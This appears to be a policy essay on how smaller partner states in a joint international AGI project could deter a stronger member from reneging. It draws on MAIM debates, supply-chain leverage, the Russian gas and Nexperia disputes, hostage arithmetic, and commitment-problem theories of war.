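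Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examined a similar regime called "Threat of Sabotage" and were unsure how stable it would be. Its stability would depend on how well states can monitor each other's projects, how effectively they can disrupt them, and the breakout time, which is the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If a rival takes three months to notice a breakout and two more to act, a state that needs only four months would break out before the rival could stop it. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt the project.

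Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. It argues that AI clearly lacks four of them, including an unmistakable red line and the ability to see an attack coming, and may lack the other three. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have hit. A state that expects its AI project to let it dominate the world may well accept a delay.

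Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even if it does not stop every project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection and has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, above all letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

The deepest disagreement is over when a state must act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear rivals could wait because each was certain it could strike second, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, using incomplete intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is about preemption, but they think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. Mazarr's argument seems stronger for crises, since a state that fears losing its chance to act has a strong incentive to act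 too soon.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then use sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

Nearly all of this debate concerns the United States and China, which have their own nuclear weapons and AI programs. A disarmed partner is in a different position. It also wants the joint AI to exist and wants to keep its share of it, whereas MAIM is meant to prevent an AI from existing. Preemptive sabotage would destroy the AI the partner joined the project to get. The partner needs a way to retaliate after a breach, which is closer to Schelling's hostages than to MAIM.

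### What a disarmed partner keeps

Forethought lists threats that other countries could use to persuade the United States to join a project instead of building AGI alone. They could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, sell them to China, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. They could also threaten to start a rival program, an "Airbus for AGI", and some could threaten cyberattacks, missile strikes or war.

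Forethought suggests that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. After the signing, the same threats would have to protect the partners' share of a finished AI, so their credibility would matter a great deal. The partners could no longer threaten to build a rival program, because they would have promised not to. The other threats would remain, but the eight smaller founders in Forethought's plan do not hold them equally.

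| Means of harm | Founders that have most of it | Time before it hurts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines and materials | Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Months to more than a year | Existing chips keep working |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | Months | An American company makes it too |
| Military force | Britain, which has nuclear weapons | Hours | Far out of proportion to most breaches |
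| Access to markets | Germany, Japan, Britain | Months | Their own companies lose the AI |
| Researchers and engineers | All, to some extent | Weeks to months | Many may refuse to come home |

The strongest item is the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. German mirrors and Japanese chemicals are almost as hard to replace. But *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that equipment makers themselves need specialized parts from abroad, just as American chip designers need Asian factories. ASML builds the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so Washington could answer a Dutch embargo by blocking their export.

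Britain draws its nuclear missiles from a stock that it shares with the United States and that the Americans maintain. Several founders could close American bases on their soil, but they rely on those bases for their own defense. New Zealand could do very little to hurt the United States.

### Whether the leverage would protect it

A disarmed partner that relies on this kind of leverage is relying on five claims:

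1. It keeps some means of harm.
2. That means survives its partner's progress in AI.
3. The harm is greater than what the partner gains from exploitation.
4. The partner believes that it would use the means.
5. It can recognize the breach that should trigger the response.

The first claim is true of the Netherlands but hardly true of New Zealand. The weaker founders could agree in advance that all eight will respond to a breach against any one of them. Forethought already wants the smaller countries to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. This would help only if the coalition held together, and governments that the United States still treated well would have the same reason to stay out of the response as they would in a vote on the kill switches.

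The second claim may be the weakest. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loser of a race to AGI has no credible second strike, because the winner dominates in every field. Less extreme progress could also erode leverage. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. Even at the lowest rate, a state cut off from new chips could, after two years, build AI that would have required nine times as many chips at the start. If AI does most of the research, recalling engineers will also have little effect.

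However, even AI would need time to build a chip factory. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, and AI chips typically last only a few years, so an embargoed state's stock would shrink. The members could also write a treaty modeled on the ABM Treaty, in which each promises not to stockpile more than, say, six months' supply of chips and not to build a domestic substitute for equipment that only a partner makes. Barnett wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated to make chips easier to track, but the same policy would also preserve the smaller founders' leverage.

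Such promises would go against what the large powers are doing. The United States has spent tens of billions of dollars to bring chip factories home. China, which has never been able to buy ASML's most advanced machines, had built a prototype of its own by early 2025, according to Reuters. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict, and Mazarr proposes dispersing and hardening it. Against a rival, this may well be safer than MAIM. But inside a shared AI project, each of these steps would make the strongest member less dependent on its partners, and a disarmed partner could do little to become more resilient in return. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would rest on threats of missile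 attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Most disarmed partners could not make such threats.

The third claim depends on how long the harm lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a partner gains 5 from exploitation. It loses nothing in the first six months of an embargo, while it uses up its stocks, and then loses 0.5 a month until it finds another supplier. If it finds one two years after the embargo starts, it loses 9, which is more than it gained. If AI helps it find a substitute within a year, it loses at most 3 and still comes out ahead.

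An embargo, like a bond, would not deter a partner that saw a chance of sole control over the most advanced AI. But most hold-up involves much smaller stakes. A partner that wants a higher price for computing time, or one more seat on a committee, stands to gain a few billion dollars, far less than it would lose if it were cut off from chipmaking equipment.

That leads to the fourth claim, because victims tend to accept modest demands. Suppose the Netherlands would lose 4 from imposing an embargo, through lost sales and American retaliation. If the United States demands 3, the Dutch government does better by giving in, however much damage the embargo could do to the United States. The leverage therefore limits exploitation to about what the victim would lose by fighting back, unless the victim can build a reputation for fighting anyway.

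The MAIM debate has a more violent version of the same problem. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could deter attacks on its data centers by threatening to escalate, and note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they think either country might take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Canada seems even less likely to go to war with the United States, which defends it.

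Partners can make economic threats more believable by making them cheaper to carry out and more automatic. They could agree to share the losses of whichever member imposes an embargo. They could also issue export licenses for chipmaking equipment that expire every three months, so that a wronged government could cut off supply by not renewing them. Tightening supply slowly would also give the other side time to back down, much as Hendrycks and Khoja hope that early, limited steps on their escalation ladder will show how serious a state is.

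The fifth claim concerns recognizing a breach, which is difficult for rivals who watch each other from outside. MIRI warns that a state can move toward a forbidden capability in small steps, none of which seems to justify a response. It also sees MAIM as circular, because states need inspections to know when a rival has crossed a line and need a believable threat to get the inspections. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never responded.

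A member of a shared AI project would be better placed than a rival to detect a breach, because its own staff would work inside the data centers. It would notice at once if it lost access. But it could still miss the copying of weights or a subtle change in the AI's goals, so it would be wiser to tie its response to something it can see, such as a refused inspection.

If the five claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. At 90% each, it would be 59%. The claims are probably not independent, since the most harmful means are also those a government is least willing to use. This kind of leverage seems a reasonable protection against moderate hold-up in the first few years, but it would be reckless to disarm relying on it alone.

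### Russian gas

Europe and Russia spent half a century making themselves vulnerable to each other through the gas trade. West Germany agreed in 1970 to supply steel pipes in exchange for Soviet gas, and many German politicians came to see the trade as a guarantee of peace. By 2021 Russia provided about 45% of the European Union's gas imports and more than half of Germany's, and Europe bought roughly three quarters of Russia's gas exports. The pipelines from the main Siberian fields led west, so Russia could not simply sell the gas to China instead.

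Russia and Europe's mutual dependence on the gas trade did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both sides had the means to do harm, and the harm was large. But Vladimir Putin evidently wanted Ukraine more than he feared losing the gas revenue, or expected to win before Europe could react. He also had good reason to think that Europe would keep buying Russian gas. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the EU left gas out of its sanctions, and the next year European companies agreed to help build another pipeline, Nord Stream 2. No agreement had ever made the gas trade conditional on Russia leaving Ukraine alone.

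In the end Russia made most of the cuts to the gas supply. It stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022 after they refused to pay in rubles, reduced the flow through the first Nord Stream pipeline in June and July, and halted it at the start of September. Explosions wrecked the pipes later that month. The European benchmark price, around €20 per megawatt-hour before the crisis, passed €300 in August. According to the think tank Bruegel, EU governments set aside more than €600 billion to shield households and companies from energy prices during the crisis, which had begun in late 2021.

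Russia suffered later, because high prices raised its oil and gas revenue in 2022 even as it sold less gas. By 2023, its pipeline deliveries to Europe had fallen by roughly four-fifths, and the state gas company, Gazprom, reported a loss of 629 billion rubles (about $7 billion), its first in more than twenty years. A government that cares mainly about the next few months may accept losses that come this late.

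Germany resembled a disarmed partner when Russia cut off its gas. It had closed most of its nuclear plants and had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by ship. It coped because other countries sold it gas, consumers used less, and it opened its first terminal in December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. A country that had closed its AI program could hardly build a frontier model in ten months, and the only seller of comparable AI might be the partner that had just cut it off.

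### Nexperia

A 2025 dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia showed how quickly a small bottleneck can cause harm. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that car manufacturers use by the hundred in every vehicle. It produces most of its silicon in Europe but sends about 70% of its output to China for packaging. On September 30 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law that had never been invoked to take the power to block the company's major decisions, saying he feared the loss of technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management.

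China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers had only a few weeks' supply of the chips, which cost a few cents each. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut it elsewhere in North America. It later estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual profit by 150 billion yen, about $1 billion.

The crisis eased after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30. China began to allow exports for civilian use, and on November 19 Karremans suspended his order, fifty days after issuing it. China did not get everything it wanted, because the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended. Meanwhile, the European headquarters had stopped sending silicon to the Chinese packaging plant, which looked for other suppliers. Using the leverage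 made both sides less dependent on each other, as it had with Russian gas.

China's threat met most of the five conditions. China had the means ready, the harm arrived within weeks, and the breach was a dated public order. China could also withstand a quarrel with the Netherlands. A disarmed partner would be the weaker party in a quarrel with the United States, and its best means of retaliation, withholding new lithography machines, would probably work more slowly because a chip factory can keep producing with its old ones.

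The Dutch government also had leverage, because ASML's machines matter far more to the world's chip industry than Nexperia's diodes do, and China still bought many of the less advanced models. There is no public sign that the Netherlands threatened to withhold the machines during those fifty days.

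## When the gain from reneging outgrows the hostage

Data centers abroad, bonds and mutual exposure to harm share a weakness. The members set their size when they sign the agreement, but the gain from reneging grows as the joint AI improves. A hostage that is more than large enough at signing may be much too small two years later.

### A hostage over three years

In an invented example, a member places a data center worth 100 within its partners' reach, and the center loses a quarter of its value each year. Reneging would gain the member 20 when the agreement is signed, and that gain doubles every year. The member keeps its word as long as it expects to lose more than it gains by reneging.

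| Time since signing | Gain from reneging | Loss if detection is certain | Expected loss if the chance of detection is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 year | 40 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 2 years | 80 | 56 | 28 |
| 3 years | 160 | 42 | 21 |

If detection is certain, the hostage deters the member for about 20 months, after which the gain from reneging exceeds the loss. If the chance of detection is 50%, it deters the member for about 11 months.

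Each doubling of the hostage's starting value postpones the failure by only about eight and a half months, so even a hostage worth 400 would fail after about three years. A hostage that never lost value, such as money, would last 28 months instead of 20. The growth of the gain therefore hastens the failure more than the hostage's loss of value does.

### How fast chips age and computing grows

AI chips rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) cites records from one research cluster whose operators replaced only six of about 1,050 Nvidia chips, less than 1% a year. Old chips lose value mainly because new ones do more for the same money. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the cost of replacing a lost data center's chips with equally powerful ones falls by about a third each year,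 slightly faster than in the example.

Market prices have been much less steady. Most observers expected the rental price of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, to fall as better chips arrived. But according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 because demand for AI had outgrown the supply of chips. Another index reached $3.28 in September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The shortage may now be ending, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November.

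Investors and executives disagree about how well chips hold their value over the longer run. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reports investor Michael Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation on their equipment by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that a working chip becomes nearly worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers pay for its output. An average loss of a quarter of a chip's value each year seems a fair guess, but a hostage made of chips could gain value one year and lose most of its value the next.

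A data center also matters for its share of the world's computing power, and this share shrinks faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a data center with 10% of the total would have less than 4% a year later and about 1.5% after two years. The size of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A state that cares about its lead over its rivals rather than money might therefore find its hostage easy to give up after a year or two.

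Nobody can measure what sole control of the joint AI would be worth, but indirect signs suggest that a yearly doubling is a cautious assumption. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a single quarter. But according to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the gain from reneging grew by only 50% a year, the hostage in the example would remain sufficient for 28 months.

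### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the causes of war. War is costly, so there is nearly always a peaceful deal that both sides would prefer. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that states may still fight because one of them is gaining power and cannot credibly promise not to use it later. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger, so it was not worth proposing.

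This can happen without bad intentions or misunderstandings. In Fearon's model, each state knows exactly what the other wants, and the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. Similarly, a disarmed partner may have more reason to fear being asked in five years to renegotiate its share than having a data center seized.

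Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how large a shift in power must be to cause a war. Suppose two states, A and B, share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. Each has an even chance of winning all that remains, so B can expect 40 a year from fighting now. If A's chance of winning later rises to 70%, A could expect 56 from a war, and B must concede that much to keep the peace. B keeps 44 and prefers to wait. If A's chance rises to 80%, A can demand 64. That would leave B only 36, so it fights now.

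For states that care enough about the future, war follows in this model if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. With d at 0.2, the limit is an increase of 25 percentage points.

The same reasoning applies to other ways of securing a share while one is strong, such as a coup. In a shared AI project, a member could secure its share by refusing to close its laboratories, or by leaving while it still has chips and engineers. The project could then fall apart before anyone had broken a promise. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to war itself and concludes that the risk of a preemptive attack would be significant as one state neared superintelligence.

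A hostage can repair the bargain by giving the rising state something to lose if it uses its new power. B needs 40 a year to stay at peace, so A must not be able to get more than 60 by fighting. When A's chance of winning is 80%, it could get 64 by fighting, so a hostage worth 4 a year to A is enough. If the chance rises to 95%, the shift in power is only half as large again, but the hostage must be four times as large, worth 16 a year, because A could now get 76 by fighting.

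### The final round

A state with a decisive lead could take back any hostage by force, not just a bond. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings cannot deter either of them, because the one who is shot could not retaliate.

Advanced AI might make reneging worth more to a state than the hostage it would lose. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, considers it plausible that the first project to build AGI could soon automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The threat of losing a data center in Germany would hardly deter a member that expected to command such a project alone.

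The member may renege even if it isn't certain that sole control would let it recover its data center or do without it. Suppose it puts the chance at 60%. After one year, when the center is worth 75, its expected loss from reneging is 30, which is less than its gain of 40. The hostage therefore stops deterring the member within the first year, even though detection is certain.

Forethought thinks threats from other countries are somewhat less likely to restrain a multilateral project, because it would have more military power and could contain the whole chip supply chain. Pooling therefore leaves outside states less able to punish a member that might take over the project, so restraint depends more on the hostages inside it. Forethought also favors an interim agreement that the members renegotiate after a fixed number of years. This is sensible when nobody knows what AGI will be like, but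 it would give the strongest member a legal opportunity to use its new bargaining power.

A state may well be unsure whether it has reached the last round. Forethought emphasizes uncertainty about how fast AI will progress, and lists bottlenecks and fast-following competitors among the possible outcomes. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If rivals stay that close, a member that takes over the joint AI may lead for about half a year and then face former partners who no longer trust it. This is some comfort, but much less if AI begins to speed up its own development.

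### Copying weights and training in secret

Partners can respond to a growing danger only if they see it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who found that investments in military power do not lead to war if everyone can observe them and they take time to pay off. A rival can then deter a state from investing by threatening to act before the investment is finished. States that want to change the balance of power therefore have a reason to hide what they are doing.

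If a member openly tripled its national stock of chips, its partners would have time to object, but they would not if it secretly copied the model weights or trained a rival model. Everyone would see a member seize a data center that was already running the joint AI, but that member would benefit before its partners had time to object.

Late detection also weakens deterrence, because the hostage loses value in the meantime. Suppose a member copies the weights at signing, and its partners have a 30% chance of discovering the theft in each of the next three years. They have about a 66% chance of discovering it within that period, but the member expects to lose only about 40 of the original 100, because the hostage will be worth less by the time they find out.

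Secret training is probably the easier breach to detect, since it takes many chips. Scher and Thiergart recommended following chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centers. Few companies make the chips, while hidden sites can be hard to find, and several small sites can train a model together. They thought inspectors might have to watch even data centers with about 5,000 chips.

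Once the inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare what each data center has reported with the work its chips could have done. The operator keeps a register, and the inspectors repeat a sample of the registered work on machines that both sides trust. If the register accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a large secret training run. Scher and Thiergart admitted that such machines would be very difficult to build. They were more hopeful about separating chips into small groups with slow connections to the outside. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions but could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run.

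Chip tracking has had large gaps in practice. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. Trade statistics can differ for innocent reasons, but that many chips would be enough for several hidden data centers of the size that worried Scher and Thiergart.

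Copying the weights takes no extra chips, so a chip register cannot reveal it. Slow connections would also help. If the only link out of the building carries one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days. A host could still carry the weights out on a disk, and the best chance of learning about that may be an employee who reports it. Scher and Thiergart thought whistleblower programs and interviews were likely to work for many kinds of violations. However, a government that stole the weights on its own soil could choose the few people who knew and threaten them with prison.

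Most of the methods reviewed in 2024 still needed years of research. If a project began soon, its members would probably have a fair chance of catching a large secret training run but a much smaller chance of catching a careful copy.

### Hostages that grow with the project

The members could keep adding to the hostage. To match the gain in the example, the giver would have to add 24 at the end of the second year, 100 at the end of the third, 200 at the end of the fourth, and 400 in the fifth. No parliament is likely to approve such a schedule in advance.

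Fixing the hostage as a share of the project is easier. Forethought's plan for a joint project already does this by placing half of the computing power outside the United States, so every expansion enlarges what the United States has abroad. If the project's computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, and each unit became a third cheaper, the replacement cost of the American share abroad would rise by about three quarters a year. A hostage that started at 100 would then stay ahead of a gain from reneging that started at 20 and doubled yearly for almost 12 years, rather than 20 months, and the members would only have to keep to the original plan.

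The giver could still stop adding data centers abroad, since each one is a separate decision. It might break even a duty to add more, as Iran did when it failed to refill its security account. The data centers already abroad must therefore be valuable enough that losing them would punish a refusal. The partners would see a refusal, so they would learn of the danger before the hostage had become too small. A fast-growing hostage also gives its holder more reason to seize it, so the partners would need to lock the chips or hold hostages from each other.

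The rule fails if the strongest member grows faster outside the project than inside it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If a member's private companies grew fourfold a year and the project threefold, the companies would more than double in size relative to the project within three years. The hostage would grow with the project but matter less and less to the member that gave it. The members could count private data centers when they set the size of the hostage, though the companies would object.

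Fearon's theory suggests that a rising state may accept such terms, since giving away part of its new strength can prevent an attack. For the same reason, great powers that expanded in earlier centuries sometimes let their rivals gain territory too, a practice called compensation.

### Disarmament in small steps

A partner could close its AI program in stages as the strongest member places more assets within the partner's reach, like the players in experiments who raised their vulnerability gradually. Powell describes a later model by Fearon that supports this approach. In the model, two states bargain over territory that gives military strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. They still never fight if a small piece of territory shifts power only a little. But the deal can break down over a mountain pass or river that gives its owner a sudden advantage.

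AI programs may have points at which power shifts suddenly, as it can when a state loses a mountain pass. A laboratory that loses a tenth of its chips can still train good models, but if it loses enough of them, it becomes too small to keep its best researchers and most of its ability disappears at once. Another sudden shift could come when the joint AI starts to do most of the research on its successor. Nobody can predict when these shifts will happen. In Powell's version of the model, a sudden shift need not cause war unless it is fairly large (at least 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the benefits), so a joint project could survive some smaller ones.

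Small steps also do more to prevent war than to protect the weaker side. In Fearon's model, the rising state always demands as much as the weaker state will give up without fighting. The weaker state loses its territory piece by piece and is never better off resisting. A partner that disarms in stages could lose its votes and computing time in the same way.

The time needed to close a program is another difficulty. A partner that closed a tenth of its program every six months would finish after five years, and by then the gain from reneging would have doubled five times, to 32 times its original size. A faster schedule would leave less time to test whether the others keep their word. The partner might do best to stop partway and keep a laboratory that could recover within a year, although this would give up some of the savings from pooling. The negotiators of 1946 never reached this choice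 because they could not agree on who should take the first step.

### Retaliation by all the holders

Suppose eight partners each hold an eighth of the hostage. After one year, a member that wrongs one of them would lose only about 9 if the victim acts alone, but 75 if all eight act together. Joint retaliation is therefore essential when many partners hold small pieces. But the loss cannot exceed the whole hostage, so the gain from reneging in the example still overtakes it after 20 months.

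After a takeover, the offender could also try to buy off the other seven by offering each continued access to the AI if it left the offender's data centers alone. The offender would lose little by giving access, which might be worth more to a small country than a building full of aging chips. A more powerful AI makes the offer more attractive, so joint retaliation becomes less reliable as the members' need for it grows.

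Automatic responses, such as expiring chip licenses or a bond that a neutral holder pays out, would help, but they work best for breaches that nobody can dispute. If one member accuses another of copying the weights and its only evidence is a suspicious network record, most governments would, probably rightly, want to investigate before seizing anything.

### Limits on how fast a lead can grow

The project could also slow the growth of the gain. If the gain rose by 20% a year instead of doubling, the hostage in the example would last almost three and a half years, or nearly nine if the giver also kept the hostage's value at 100. The members could, for example, allow a much larger training run only after everyone had brought their hostages up to date. This gives inspectors time to work and fits Powell's theory, in which a large, sudden shift in power breaks a deal.

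*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty with a strict limit on training. To stop progress toward superintelligence, the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban would rule out even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about four times the permitted computing. A project that wanted to build the best AI in the world would have to set its limit far higher and raise it in stages.

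Because better methods would weaken any limit on computing, the draft would also restrict some research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions. Compliance would be very hard to check in a member's secret laboratories, where a few good ideas might be worth as much as thousands of chips.

Rivals outside the project would not be bound by its limits. The draft estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A project without China could therefore not slow down for long without losing its lead. The strongest member could always cite Chinese progress as a reason to lift the limit, and its partners could not easily tell whether it was sincere.
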